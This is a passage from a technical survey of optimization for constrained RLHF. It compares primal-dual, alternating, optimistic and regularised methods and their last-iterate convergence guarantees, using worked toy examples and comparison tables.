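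$$\frac1T\sum_{t}h_t\;\ge\;-\frac{\lambda_{\text{end}}-\lambda_{\text{start}}}{\alpha T}.$$

If the multiplier stays within a fixed range, the average violation shrinks in proportion to $1/T$. This holds even if the policies swing widely, because slack in some steps cancels violations in others.

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that storing all the iterates in a mixture takes a lot of memory. A model with 7 billion parameters occupies 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 1,000 iterates would fill 14 terabytes. They also object that a mixture satisfies the constraint only on average over the random draw.

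With several constraints, a mixture can satisfy all of them although every member violates one. Suppose a developer requires both harmlessness and truthfulness, and training alternates between two policies with these average constraint rewards:

| | Harmlessness | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| First policy | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Second policy | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| Equal mixture | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The mixture meets both thresholds by a margin. If the developer draws one policy from it and releases that policy to everyone, the policy will certainly violate one of the thresholds. With a single constraint, at least one policy in the mixture has to satisfy it, because if they all violated it, their average would too.

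### Averaging the weights

Storing one network whose weights are the average of all the iterates would save memory, but this network generally behaves differently from the mixture. In the toy problem of Li and colleagues, a policy with a single parameter $\theta$ gives the first response with probability $1/(1+e^\theta)$, and the constraint limits this probability to 30%. Suppose training stored four iterates, one with $\theta=-12$ and three with $\theta=3$. The policy with $\theta=-12$ gives the first response almost every time and the others give it about 5% of the time, so the mixture gives it 29% of the time and satisfies the constraint. The policy with the average parameter, $\theta=-0.75$, gives it 68% of the time.

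Convergence theorems for averaged iterates require the Lagrangian to be concave in what the algorithm averages, but it isn't concave in the network weights. Cai and colleagues give this as one reason to study the iterates themselves. Averaging the weights of neighbouring checkpoints may still work well in practice, but the theorems don't cover it.

### Rotation in a bilinear game

The standard example of circling is a game in which one player chooses $x$ to minimise the product $xy$ and the other chooses $y$ to maximise it. The solution is $x=y=0$. If both players take gradient steps of size $\eta$ at the same time, the updates are

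$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta\,y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+\eta\,x_t.$$

Each step is perpendicular to the line from the solution to the current point, so it ends slightly farther from the solution. Squaring and adding the two updates shows that each step multiplies the squared distance from the solution by exactly $1+\eta^2$. With $\eta=0.1$, each step multiplies the distance by $\sqrt{1.01}$, or about 1.005, and 1,000 steps multiply it by about 145.

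Li and colleagues use the same kind of game to argue that simultaneous updates converge only on average. But *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) proves that even the average diverges when the step size is fixed and $x$ and $y$ have no limits. After 1,000 steps of size 0.1 from a starting distance of 1, the average of the iterates is about 1.4 from the solution.

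The average does converge if the players take turns, with the second player responding to $x_{t+1}$ instead of $x_t$. The iterates themselves then neither approach the solution nor diverge. Starting from $x=1$ and $y=0$ with steps of 0.1, their distance from the solution stays between 0.98 and 1.03, and after 1,000 steps their average is at most 0.02 from it. According to Gidel and colleagues, the average also converges if the problem bounds the iterates, with an error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt t$. Classical guarantees for constrained training cover this bounded case, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and Slater's condition limits the range of multipliers worth searching.

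### Does constrained RLHF rotate in the same way?

Li and colleagues conclude from the bilinear game that plain primal-dual updates may also fail in constrained RLHF. But the game's objective is linear in each player's variable, whereas the KL penalty makes the RLHF Lagrangian curved in the policy. The calculations below, which are not in their paper, test whether this curvature stops the rotation. They apply the plain update rules to the paper's simple two-response example, with $\beta=0.05$ and the paper's step size of 0.6 for both the policy and the multiplier.

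Let $u$ be the log-odds of the first response minus their value under the reference policy, and let $v=\lambda-1$ be the error in the multiplier. Both are zero at the solution. A natural gradient step on the policy gives

$$u_{t+1}=(1-0.6\beta)\,u_t-0.6\,v_t=0.97\,u_t-0.6\,v_t.$$

The multiplier rises by $0.6(p-0.3)$, where $p$ is the probability of the first response. Near the solution, $p-0.3$ is about $0.21u$, because a small change in log-odds changes a probability by $p(1-p)$ times as much. A simultaneous update uses the old policy for this step, and an alternating update uses the new one:

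$$\text{simultaneous: }\begin{pmatrix}0.97&-0.6\\0.126&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad\text{alternating: }\begin{pmatrix}0.97&-0.6\\0.122&0.924\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying $(u,v)$ by either matrix gives its value after the next step. Both matrices have complex eigenvalues, so they produce spirals, with a full turn about every 23 steps. Whether a spiral goes inward or outward depends on the matrix's determinant. Each step multiplies areas by the determinant and distances, on average, by its square root.

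The determinant is 1.0456 for simultaneous updates, so errors grow by about 2.3% per step and double every 31 steps. For alternating updates it is 0.97, so errors shrink by 1.5% per step and halve every 46 steps. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses a standard theorem for such problems, which guarantees that if errors shrink in the linear approximation, the true updates converge linearly from any starting point close enough to the solution. The last iterate of the plain method therefore converges on this example with alternating updates of the policy and multiplier.

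Ordinary gradients instead of natural ones change the determinants to 1.0096 and 0.9937, with the same conclusion.

### The role of the step size

For a policy step $\alpha_\pi$ and a multiplier step $\alpha_\lambda$, the determinants are

$$\text{simultaneous: }1-\alpha_\pi\beta+\alpha_\pi\alpha_\lambda V,\qquad\text{alternating: }1-\alpha_\pi\beta,$$

where $V$ is the variance of the constraint reward at the solution, 0.21 in this example. The term $\alpha_\pi\beta$ is the damping from the KL penalty. With simultaneous updates, the last term works against it and wins if the multiplier moves too fast. The determinant falls below 1 when

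$$\alpha_\lambda<\frac{\beta}{V}=\frac{0.05}{0.21}\approx0.238.$$

The policy step cancels out of this condition. The limit also equals the reciprocal of the dual function's curvature at the solution, which was 4.2.

| Update order | Multiplier step | Change in error per step, near the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 0.6 | Grows by 2.3% |
| Simultaneous | 0.238 | None |
| Simultaneous | 0.1 | Shrinks by 0.9% |
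| Alternating | 0.6 | Shrinks by 1.5% |
| Alternating | 0.1 | Shrinks by 1.5% |

Alternating updates tolerate much larger steps. With a policy step of 0.6, they remain stable near the solution up to a multiplier step of about 31. More policy training between multiplier steps doesn't necessarily help. If the algorithm finds the exact best policy every time, the multiplier step must stay below $2/4.2$, or about 0.48. With a multiplier step of 0.6, each update overshoots the correct multiplier, so the error changes sign and grows by 52%.

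The formulas also hold for any number of prompts and responses if one constraint binds and every response has its own adjustable probability. $V$ is then the variance of the constraint reward among responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. If this reward has a standard deviation of 2, so that $V=4$, and $\beta=0.05$, simultaneous updates need a multiplier step below 0.0125. A developer can estimate $V$ from samples, but it may differ between the start of training and the solution.

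Without a KL penalty, the damping disappears. The determinant is then above 1 for simultaneous updates and exactly 1 for alternating ones, as in the bilinear game, and neither converges. Lu and colleagues tested this case on a problem with two actions, which is the toy problem with $\beta=0$. The best policy again chooses the first action 30% of the time. The policy kept oscillating over 1,000 steps of an established primal-dual method. This is a real failure of the last iterate, but in a problem without the KL penalty that RLHF normally includes.

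### What happens further from the solution

The linear approximation applies only near the solution, and training usually starts elsewhere. The next table shows the exact updates starting from the reference policy and a multiplier of zero, with both step sizes set to 0.6.

| Step | Simultaneous: first response | Simultaneous: multiplier | Alternating: first response | Alternating: multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
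| 0 | 30% | 0 | 30% | 0 |
| 5 | 82% | 0.78 | 75% | 0.99 |
| 12 | 18% | 2.32 | 18% | 1.77 |
| 20 | 0.7% | 1.12 | 7% | 0.67 |
| 30 | 34% | 0 | 62% | 1.01 |
| 35 | 82% | 0.88 | 35% | 1.60 |

The multiplier starts too low, so the policy at first moves towards the forbidden response. By the time the multiplier reaches its correct value of 1, the policy is far over the limit, so the multiplier keeps rising. The policy then overshoots in the other direction.

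With alternating updates, each swing is smaller than the one before. The share of forbidden responses peaks first at 75%, then at 62%. With simultaneous updates, the swings settle into a cycle of about 29 steps and stay the same size. They stop growing because the multiplier can't fall below zero and because the variance $p(1-p)$ is small when the policy is nearly certain, so the KL damping dominates.

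During this cycle the policy exceeds the limit in about 11 of every 29 steps. Its average share of forbidden responses is 28%, so a mixture of all the iterates satisfies the constraint and comes close to the best policy. But the final policy depends on when training stops. It almost never gives the first response after 20 steps and gives it 82% of the time after 35.

Li and colleagues describe the plain updates in their test as divergent, and their figure caption mentions persistent oscillations. The cycle above matches the caption, which suggests that they updated the policy and the multiplier simultaneously. In their general scheme for published algorithms, however, each multiplier step uses the new policy, and the plain method converges here with such alternating updates. The example therefore supports the claim that simultaneous updates fail when the multiplier step is too large, which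 is narrower than the conclusion they draw.

In real training the two update orders are less distinct. *Safe RLHF* uses a running average of costs that includes costs from earlier policies, and this delay makes the method behave more like simultaneous updates, or worse.

### Earlier theorems on one-sided curvature

Li and colleagues also state that gradient methods converge linearly only if the problem is curved on both sides, meaning strongly concave in the policy and strongly convex in the multipliers. The Lagrangian is linear in the multipliers, so it doesn't meet this condition. But curvature on one side can be enough, as Du and Hu (2018), in *Linear Convergence of the Primal-Dual Gradient Method for Convex-Concave Saddle Point Problems*, had already proved. They study problems of the form

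$$\min_x\max_y\; f(x)+y^\top Ax-g(y),$$

where $f$ is convex, $g$ is strongly convex, and both are smooth, meaning that their gradients can't change abruptly. In constrained RLHF, $x$ corresponds to the multipliers, $y$ to the policy, $g$ to the KL penalty minus the reward, and the matrix $A$ to the constraint rewards. The theorem requires $A$ to have full column rank, so every change in the multipliers must affect the policy's incentives. Plain simultaneous updates then converge linearly in the last iterate, provided the step sizes are suitable.

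Under the rank condition, curvature on one side can be enough for both the policy and the multipliers to converge, because a wrong multiplier shifts the policy and that shift corrects the multiplier. Two identical constraints would break the condition, because only the sum of their multipliers affects the policy.

Du and Hu's formula gives conservative step sizes. For the quadratic approximation of the toy problem around its solution, it gives a multiplier step of 0.04, one sixth of the 0.238 limit, although the formula pairs that step with a different kind of policy step. Zhang and colleagues prove that both update orders converge linearly under similar one-sided conditions.

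None of these theorems covers constrained RLHF directly. Du and Hu assume unconstrained variables, but multipliers can't be negative and probabilities must add up to one. The slope of the KL penalty also becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero, so the penalty isn't smooth there. The theorems do show that plain updates need not fail just because the Lagrangian is linear in the multipliers.

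The advantage of alternating updates is best established for problems with curvature on both sides. For these problems, Zhang and colleagues find that the number of steps grows with $\kappa$ for alternating updates near the solution and with $\kappa^2$ for simultaneous ones, where the condition number $\kappa$ is the ratio of the problem's largest curvature to its smallest. For $\kappa=100$, their guaranteed rates halve the error in about 140 steps with alternating updates and about 28,000 with simultaneous ones. Lee, Cho and Yun (2024), in *Fundamental Benefit of Alternating Updates in Minimax Optimization*, prove that alternating updates are also faster from any starting point, by showing that the worst case for alternating updates needs fewer steps than simultaneous updates require. They also confirm that neither order converges on bilinear problems.

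Simultaneous and alternating updates both converge near the toy problem's solution if the multiplier step is small enough, but simultaneous updates are slower. With a multiplier step of 0.1, the error halves every 79 steps for simultaneous updates and every 46 for alternating updates. To show an advantage on this problem, optimistic updates have to improve on both figures, not only on the simultaneous run with steps of 0.6.

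## Two remedies: optimistic updates and regularisation

In the bilinear game, each player chooses a direction based on the current point, but that direction is out of date once the other player moves. Optimistic updates address this by using a prediction of the next gradient for each step. Regularisation adds curvature to the problem so that the iterates spiral inwards. Researchers have tried both methods in constrained sequential decision problems, and some of those results carry over to RLHF.

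### Predicting the next gradient

The oldest method of the first kind is the extragradient method, which Korpelevich introduced in 1976. Let $z=(x,y)$ be the position of both players and $g(z)$ the direction in which they want to move. For the game $xy$, this direction is $g(z)=(-y,x)$. The method takes a trial step, computes the directions at the trial point, returns to the start and takes the real step with the new directions:

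$$z_{t+1/2}=z_t+\eta\,g(z_t),\qquad z_{t+1}=z_t+\eta\,g(z_{t+1/2}).$$

For the game $xy$, this works out as

$$x_{t+1}=(1-\eta^2)\,x_t-\eta\,y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=(1-\eta^2)\,y_t+\eta\,x_t.$$

Each step multiplies the squared distance from the solution by $(1-\eta^2)^2+\eta^2=1-\eta^2+\eta^4$. With $\eta=0.1$ this is 0.9901, so the distance shrinks by 0.5% per step, whereas plain simultaneous updates increase it by 0.5%.

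The extragradient method computes two gradients per step, which doubles the cost. A variant that Popov published in 1980 needs only one, because it takes the trial step with the gradient from the previous trial point. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Last-iterate Convergence in Constrained Saddle-point Optimization*, identify it with the method now called optimistic gradient descent-ascent. Writing $\hat z_t$ for the real positions, $z_t$ for the trial points and $g_t$ for $g(z_t)$, the updates are

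$$z_t=\hat z_t+\eta\,g_{t-1},\qquad \hat z_{t+1}=\hat z_t+\eta\,g_t.$$

If nothing limits the variables, eliminating $\hat z$ leaves a single rule:

$$z_{t+1}=z_t+\eta\,(2g_t-g_{t-1}).$$

The direction $2g_t-g_{t-1}$ equals $g_t+(g_t-g_{t-1})$, which assumes that the gradient will change by as much as it did last time. The ideal would be to step with the gradient at the destination, as the proximal point method does, but this requires solving an equation at every step. *Convergence Rate of O(1/k) for Optimistic Gradient and Extra-gradient Methods* (2019) analyses both methods as approximations of the proximal point method. The approximation is very close in the game $xy$:

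| Method, with steps of 0.1 | Gradients per step | Change in distance per step | Distance after 1,000 steps, from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, simultaneous | 1 | +0.50% | 145 |
| Extragradient | 2 | −0.50% | 0.007 |
| Optimistic | 1 | −0.51% | 0.006 |
| Proximal point | An equation to solve | −0.50% | 0.007 |

Optimistic updates also converge faster than plain ones on the two-response toy problem with $\beta=0.05$. In the linear approximation near the solution, with a policy step of 0.6 and a multiplier step of 0.1, the error halves in 32 steps with optimistic updates, compared with 79 for plain simultaneous updates and 46 for plain alternating ones. With a multiplier step of 0.6, optimistic updates need 11 steps, while alternating updates still need 46 and simultaneous ones diverge. But the advantage depends on the step sizes. Raising the policy step from 0.6 to about 2.3 makes plain alternating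 updates as fast as optimistic ones at 0.6.

### When convergence is linear

Optimistic updates don't always converge linearly. Wei and colleagues derive a general condition from a simple fact about the method. If the step size is at most $1/(8L)$, where $L$ limits how fast the gradients can change, then

$$\Theta_{t+1}\le\Theta_t-\tfrac{15}{16}\,\zeta_t.$$

Here $\Theta_t$ is the squared distance to the set of solutions plus a small correction, and $\zeta_t$ is the sum of the squared lengths of the moves in step $t$. Therefore $\Theta_t$ never grows, and a long move reduces it substantially. However, the method may move very little while still far from a solution.

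Linear convergence follows if a small move implies that the solution is near. If $\zeta_t\ge c\,\Theta_{t+1}$ for some fixed $c>0$, each step divides $\Theta$ by at least $1+\tfrac{15}{16}c$. To guarantee this, Wei and colleagues require an error bound, which they call saddle-point metric subregularity:

$$\sup_{z'}\frac{g(z)\cdot(z'-z)}{\|z'-z\|}\;\ge\;C\,\operatorname{dist}(z)^{1+p}\qquad\text{for some }C>0,\;p\ge0.$$

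The left side is the steepest rate of improvement from $z$ towards another permitted point, and $\operatorname{dist}(z)$ is the distance from $z$ to the nearest solution. If $p=0$, this rate is at least proportional to the distance, and the last iterate converges linearly. If $p>0$, the rate can shrink faster than the distance near the solution, and Wei and colleagues guarantee only that the squared distance shrinks like $t^{-1/p}$.

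The game $xy$ satisfies the condition with $C=1$ and $p=0$. With a step size of 0.1, the theorem guarantees that the squared distance shrinks by 0.2% per step in the long run, about a fifth of the true rate.

Problems with curvature on both sides also have $p=0$. So do all bilinear games whose permitted set has only flat faces, even those with several solutions. Constrained RLHF without a KL penalty is such a game in distribution space, however many constraints it has, because the Lagrangian is linear in the probabilities and in the multipliers, and the limits on both are flat. In the toy problem with $\beta=0$, the Lagrangian is $0.3+(p-0.3)(1-\lambda)$, which is the game $xy$ with a shifted centre. Plain updates fail to converge on it in either order, while optimistic updates converge linearly.

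A curved boundary on the permitted set can rule out linear convergence. Wei and colleagues construct a bilinear game with such a boundary, in which the squared distance can't shrink faster than $1/t^2$. The theorem doesn't apply directly to problems with a KL penalty, because the penalty isn't smooth near zero probabilities, so no finite $L$ exists.

### Rates that hold for every game

The constant $C$ can be arbitrarily small, so a linear rate in each game doesn't give a common rate for all of them. *Last Iterate is Slower than Averaged Iterate* (Golowich, Pattathil and colleagues, 2020) proves that the duality gap of the last extragradient iterate shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$ on smooth convex-concave problems, and that no better general rate is possible. The averaged iterate achieves $1/T$. *Tight last-iterate convergence rates for no-regret learning in multi-player games* (Golowich, Pattathil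 and Daskalakis, 2020) proves the same last-iterate rate for optimistic gradient steps of constant size. Halving the duality gap in the worst case therefore takes four times as many steps for the last iterate and twice as many for the average.

The game $\sigma xy$ explains how this fits with linear convergence. The distance shrinks by about $\eta^2\sigma^2/2$ per step, and if each player can move by at most 1 from zero, the gap is roughly $\sigma$ times the distance. Starting from a distance of 1, the gap after $T$ steps is therefore about

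$$\sigma\,e^{-\eta^2\sigma^2T/2}.$$

The gap is small both when $\sigma$ is large, because the exponential is small, and when $\sigma$ is small, because the payoffs are small. For a given $T$, the gap is largest at $\sigma=1/(\eta\sqrt T)$, where it is about $0.61/(\eta\sqrt T)$. With $\eta=0.1$ and 10,000 steps, the worst game has $\sigma=0.1$ and a gap of about 0.06. The average of its iterates has a gap below 0.002, because points on opposite sides of the solution cancel.

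Cai, Kroer and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, explain why optimistic multiplicative weights, which multiplies probabilities instead of adding to them, has no common last-iterate rate. Their example is a game in which each player has two actions. The entries are the losses of the first player, who chooses the row:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12+\delta&\tfrac12\\[2pt]0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

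With $\delta=0.01$, the only solution is for the row player to choose the first row 99% of the time and the column player to choose the first column 49.5% of the time. A run from equal probabilities goes wrong in three stages:

1. The column player moves towards the second column, which makes the first row attractive, and the row player soon chooses it more than 99% of the time.
2. The column player now does better in the first column, but by at most $\delta$ per round, so the return takes on the order of $1/\delta$ rounds. Throughout that time, the first row keeps building up a lead over the second in total past losses.
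3. When the column player passes the solution, the row player should start to move back. But multiplicative weights depend on total past losses, so working off the lead takes on the order of $1/\delta$ further rounds. Meanwhile the column player overshoots.

The gap then still exceeds a fixed constant, however small $\delta$ is. In one simulation, the probability of the first row came within $e^{-50}$ of 1, and the researchers had to compute with 1,000 digits. Optimistic gradient steps avoid the problem because they cap a probability at 1 and discard the excess, so no lead accumulates there.

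Wei and colleagues had proved that optimistic multiplicative weights converges linearly in games with a unique solution. This game has one, so the rate in their theorem must depend on the game. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) proves a linear rate for a broad family of optimistic methods, including multiplicative weights, under a regularity condition on the game. Where this result covers games of this kind, its rate must also depend on the game. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) also reports that one published last-iterate rate of about $1/T$ has an incomplete proof and holds only for some steps.

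This matters for language models because natural policy gradient steps are multiplicative. With a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$, however, a policy step of size $\alpha_\pi$ first multiplies the log-ratio between the policy and the reference policy by $1-\alpha_\pi\beta$. With $\alpha_\pi=0.6$ and $\beta=0.05$, this factor is 0.97, so the influence of an old gradient halves every 23 steps. With $\beta=0.001$, halving would take about 1,150 steps. The game above has no such penalty, so its slow convergence doesn't transfer to RLHF with a substantial one.

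### Optimistic methods in constrained MDPs

Most last-iterate theorems for constrained reinforcement learning concern constrained Markov decision processes (constrained MDPs). In a constrained MDP, an agent observes a state, chooses an action, earns a reward and one or more constraint rewards, and moves to a new state that depends on the action. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 reduces the value of later rewards. The agent must maximise its total discounted reward while keeping the discounted total of each constraint reward above a threshold.

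The RLHF objective is concave in distribution space, but it loses this concavity when an agent takes several steps in a row. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for turning left twice or right twice. Always turning left or always turning right earns 1, but tossing a coin at each turn earns only 0.5 on average. Theorems about concave problems therefore don't apply directly.

Moskovitz and co-authors brought optimistic updates to constrained MDPs in 2023 with ReLOAD, which uses multiplicative steps for the policy. They proved that the last iterate converges but gave no rate. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, proved a linear rate for a similar method. Their method applies Popov's scheme to the policy and the multiplier at the same time, with Euclidean steps on the table of probabilities.

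In the theorem, each step divides the bound on the squared distance to the solution by $1+C$. The constant $C$ depends on the number of states and actions, the margin in Slater's condition, the probability of the rarest starting state, and an unspecified constant $c$. The toy problem with $\beta=0$ satisfies the theorem's assumptions. If $c=1$ and the step size is 1/8, the largest that the theorem could allow, $C$ is about 0.00002 and the bound halves every 34,000 steps. The actual squared distance halves every 88 steps near the solution. With 1,000 equally likely prompts instead of one, $C$ would be $10^{12}$ times smaller if $c$ stays the same. The theorem establishes that convergence is linear, but a developer can't use it to work out how long to train.

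In an experiment with a step size of 0.1, the optimistic method barely oscillated, reached the highest reward of the four methods compared and met the constraint at the end. An established primal-dual method without optimism or regularisation kept oscillating, and its final policy violated the constraint.

### Adding curvature instead

The second remedy changes the problem. Ding and colleagues also analyse a method without prediction, which works on the regularised Lagrangian

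$$L_\tau(\pi,\lambda)=L(\pi,\lambda)+\tau\Big(\mathcal H(\pi)+\tfrac12\lambda^2\Big).$$

The regularised objective $L_\tau$ is maximised over the policy and minimised over the multiplier. The entropy $\mathcal H(\pi)$, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions, adds curvature in the policy, and the squared term adds curvature in the multiplier. The regularised problem has a unique saddle point. Plain simultaneous updates converge linearly to a neighbourhood of that point, and the neighbourhood's size depends on the ratio of the step size to $\tau$.

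The regularised saddle point differs slightly from the solution of the original problem. A penalty of $\frac\mu2\lambda^2$ on the multiplier moves the minimum of the dual function to a point where its slope is $-\mu\lambda$. This slope is the average constraint reward, so the policy at that point violates the constraint by $\mu\lambda$.

The toy problem with $\beta=0.05$ shows the drawback of such a penalty. With steps of 0.6, a penalty with $\mu=0.1$ is just enough to make plain simultaneous updates converge near the solution. Errors then shrink by about 0.1% per step, but the updates converge to a policy that gives the forbidden response 40% of the time instead of 30%. Reducing the multiplier step to 0.1 instead also makes the updates converge, without introducing bias.

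A small bias therefore requires weak regularisation, which in turn requires small steps. To bring the shortfall and the violation below $\varepsilon$, Ding and colleagues set $\tau$ proportional to $\varepsilon^2$ and the step size proportional to $\varepsilon^4$. Errors shrink at a rate proportional to the product of $\tau$ and the step size, so the method needs about $\varepsilon^{-6}$ steps, and halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the number of steps by 64. A developer can remove the remaining violation by training with a threshold slightly stricter than required. Ding and colleagues prove that, for small $\varepsilon$, there is a margin for which the last policy satisfies the original constraint and loses no more than $\varepsilon$ in reward.

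Two papers from 2024 also use regularisation. According to Lu and colleagues' review of earlier work, Müller and co-authors regularise both the policy and the multipliers, and need about $\varepsilon^{-10}$ policy gradients. Montenegro and co-authors regularise only the multipliers and need about $\varepsilon^{-2}$, but with constants that may be unbounded.

### Tracking a moving target

Lu and colleagues start from dual descent, which works like repeated dualisation. They add entropy with weight $\tau$ to the objective, which makes the best policy unique for every set of multipliers, as the KL penalty does in RLHF. They also penalise the multipliers by $\frac\mu2\|\lambda\|^2$. The update with step size $\alpha$ is

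$$\lambda_{t+1}=\operatorname{Proj}\big[(1-\alpha\mu)\,\lambda_t-\alpha\,\tilde h_t\big],$$

where $\tilde h_t$ is the vector of average constraint rewards of the current policy, and the projection keeps each multiplier between zero and a limit from Slater's condition. The factor $1-\alpha\mu$ also discounts old errors. If an inaccurate policy gives a wrong $\tilde h_t$, its effect on the multipliers fades geometrically, whereas without the penalty such errors would accumulate.

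To avoid solving the policy problem for every multiplier step, the researchers ask whether a single natural policy gradient step is enough. If the multipliers move slowly, the best policy moves slowly too, and a policy that starts each step from its previous position can follow it. Let $\Phi_t$ measure the distance between the current policy and the best policy for the current multipliers. For one policy step per multiplier step, their lemma has the form

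$$\Phi_{t+1}\le\frac{1+\gamma}{2}\,\big(\Phi_t+\text{constant}\cdot\|\lambda_{t+1}-\lambda_t\|\big).$$

Each step reduces the old error by a fixed factor and adds an error for the movement of the target. The error therefore settles at a level proportional to the multiplier step. (The main text gives the change in the multipliers as of order $\alpha\mu$. It is of order $\alpha$, because the average constraint rewards don't shrink with $\mu$. The published rates agree with the larger figure.)

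A second lemma shows that once the policy is close to its target, the error after a step is at most a constant times the square of the old error plus the movement. A policy that starts close therefore stays much closer than the first lemma guarantees. Getting close at the beginning takes only about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ extra policy steps with the first multipliers held fixed.

The published rates follow from how large a multiplier step each version allows. Both $\tau$ and $\mu$ have to be about $\varepsilon$ to keep the bias small. The multipliers approach their target at a rate of $\alpha\mu$ per step, so they need about $1/(\alpha\varepsilon)$ steps. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

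| Policy steps per multiplier step | Multiplier step $\alpha$ | Policy gradients needed | For $\varepsilon=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough to solve the policy problem accurately | $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | 100 |
| One | $\varepsilon^4$ | $\varepsilon^{-5}$ | 100,000 |
| One, after a good start | $\varepsilon^{2.5}$ | $\varepsilon^{-3.5}$ | 3,200 |
| Two, after a good start | $\varepsilon^{1.75}$ | $\varepsilon^{-2.75}$ | 560 |

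Without the penalty on the multipliers, the first two rates worsen to $\varepsilon^{-4}$ and $\varepsilon^{-7}$.

Lu and colleagues also prove last-iterate convergence, but in a weaker sense than Ding and colleagues. Their algorithm takes the multipliers from the final round and retrains the initial policy with those multipliers fixed, instead of returning the final round's policy. This gives a single policy that a developer can deploy without a mixture, but the procedure resembles one-shot dualisation more than an ordinary training run. Ding and colleagues had already contrasted their guarantee with results of this type, because theirs covers every policy from some step onwards and so rules out later oscillations.

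### How the theorems compare

Lu and colleagues compare their results with earlier ones by counting policy gradient computations. The next table gives the main entries for problems with a finite number of states and actions. As before, it omits logarithmic factors unless the whole rate is logarithmic. It includes the methods of Ying and co-authors (2022) and Gladin and co-authors (2023), which both solve the policy problem in an inner loop. "Coverage" means that every state must have a positive probability of being the starting state.

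| Method | Constraints | Gradients for error $\varepsilon$ | Needs coverage | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and co-authors | Several | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | Yes | Inner loop |
| Gladin and co-authors | Several | $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | Yes | Inner loop; only for very small $\varepsilon$ |
| ReLOAD | Several | No rate | No | |
| Ding and colleagues, regularised | One | $\varepsilon^{-6}$ | Yes | Keeps all probabilities above a minimum |
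| Ding and colleagues, optimistic | One | $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | Yes | Constants may be unbounded |
| Müller and co-authors | Several | $\varepsilon^{-10}$ | No | Fixed number of actions per episode |
| Montenegro and co-authors | Several | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | Yes | Constants may be unbounded |
| Lu and colleagues, inner loop | Several | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | No | Inner loop |
| Lu and colleagues, one step | Several | $\varepsilon^{-5}$ | No | |
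| Lu and colleagues, one step after a good start | Several | $\varepsilon^{-3.5}$ | No | |

The entries for Ding and colleagues differ from their paper in three places. They write that their regularised method does not need a starting distribution that covers the states. They assume a single constraint, but only to simplify the notation, and state that the algorithms and theory extend to several. For the optimistic method, they give $\log^2(1/\varepsilon)$ steps instead of the entry's $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

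A better exponent doesn't always mean a faster method, because the constants differ so much. The optimistic method has by far the best rate among those without an inner loop, yet its guarantee for the toy problem was hundreds of times too pessimistic even with a favourable value of $c$. Lu and colleagues tested their one-step method on small problems with tables of probabilities. Given a head start of 50 policy steps, it converged faster than five other methods, including ReLOAD and the regularised method of Ding and colleagues. They tuned every method by grid search and kept only settings whose final violation was at most 0.001.

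Results for policies that share parameters across states are weaker. Lu and colleagues extend the $\varepsilon^{-3.5}$ rate to log-linear policies, which compute each action's score as a weighted sum of fixed features. This requires the features to represent the value of every action to within about $\varepsilon^4$, or 0.0001 for $\varepsilon=0.1$.

### What carries over to RLHF

Because a whole response counts as a single action, constrained RLHF is a constrained MDP with $\gamma=0$ in which the prompts are the states. Several of the difficulties above then disappear:

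- Every prompt in the training distribution is a possible starting state, so the coverage assumption holds automatically. Removing it, one of the main advances of Lu and colleagues, makes no difference here.
- Each episode has exactly one action, so the restriction to a fixed number of actions in the work of Müller and co-authors is harmless.
- The problem is concave in distribution space. Ding and colleagues note that without transitions between states it becomes a bilinear game, for which other researchers had already proved last-iterate convergence of optimistic methods.

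In theory, the tracking problem also disappears. The second lemma of Lu and colleagues contains the factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is zero for $\gamma=0$. With their policy step size of $1/\tau$, a single natural gradient step gives exactly the best policy for the current multipliers. One step per multiplier update is then the same as an accurate inner loop, so the rate improves from $\varepsilon^{-3.5}$ to $\varepsilon^{-2}$.

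For a neural network, that single step would be a complete training run. Real training takes much smaller steps, so the policy lags behind its target. In the toy problem with $\beta=0.05$ and a policy step of 0.6, each step removes 3% of the remaining error in the log-odds. If the multiplier rises by 0.001 per step, the target log-odds fall by 0.02 per step, and the lag settles at about 0.65. The policy would then give the forbidden response 45% of the time when its target is 30%. If the multiplier rises ten times more slowly, the lag falls to 0.065 and the share of forbidden responses to about 31%.

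The KL penalty plays the role of the entropy term, since entropy is a constant minus the KL divergence from a uniform policy. Theorems for constrained MDPs shrink the entropy weight with $\varepsilon$ because the entropy term distorts the objective, but in RLHF the penalty is part of the objective and $\beta$ stays fixed. With $\tau$ fixed, the analysis by Lu and colleagues allows a constant multiplier step size when the policy steps are exact, and the number of steps falls from about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ to about $\varepsilon^{-1}$.

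Even the penalty on the multipliers may be unnecessary, since the linear convergence that Huang and colleagues proved for one-shot dualisation holds without it when the optimal multipliers are unique. The penalty is more useful when constraints nearly duplicate each other. For two identical constraints, it selects the solution that divides the total weight equally between them, but it also causes a small constraint violation.

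The size of the response space remains an obstacle. In the first tracking analysis of Lu and colleagues, the bound on the error in the dual gradient is proportional to the number of actions, which is about $10^{47}$ for responses of only ten tokens. The regularised method of Ding and colleagues depends mainly on the logarithm of this number, about 108 in the same case, but also requires a minimum probability for every response. Li and colleagues instead combine optimistic updates with the fixed KL penalty of RLHF.

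## From exact distributions to neural networks

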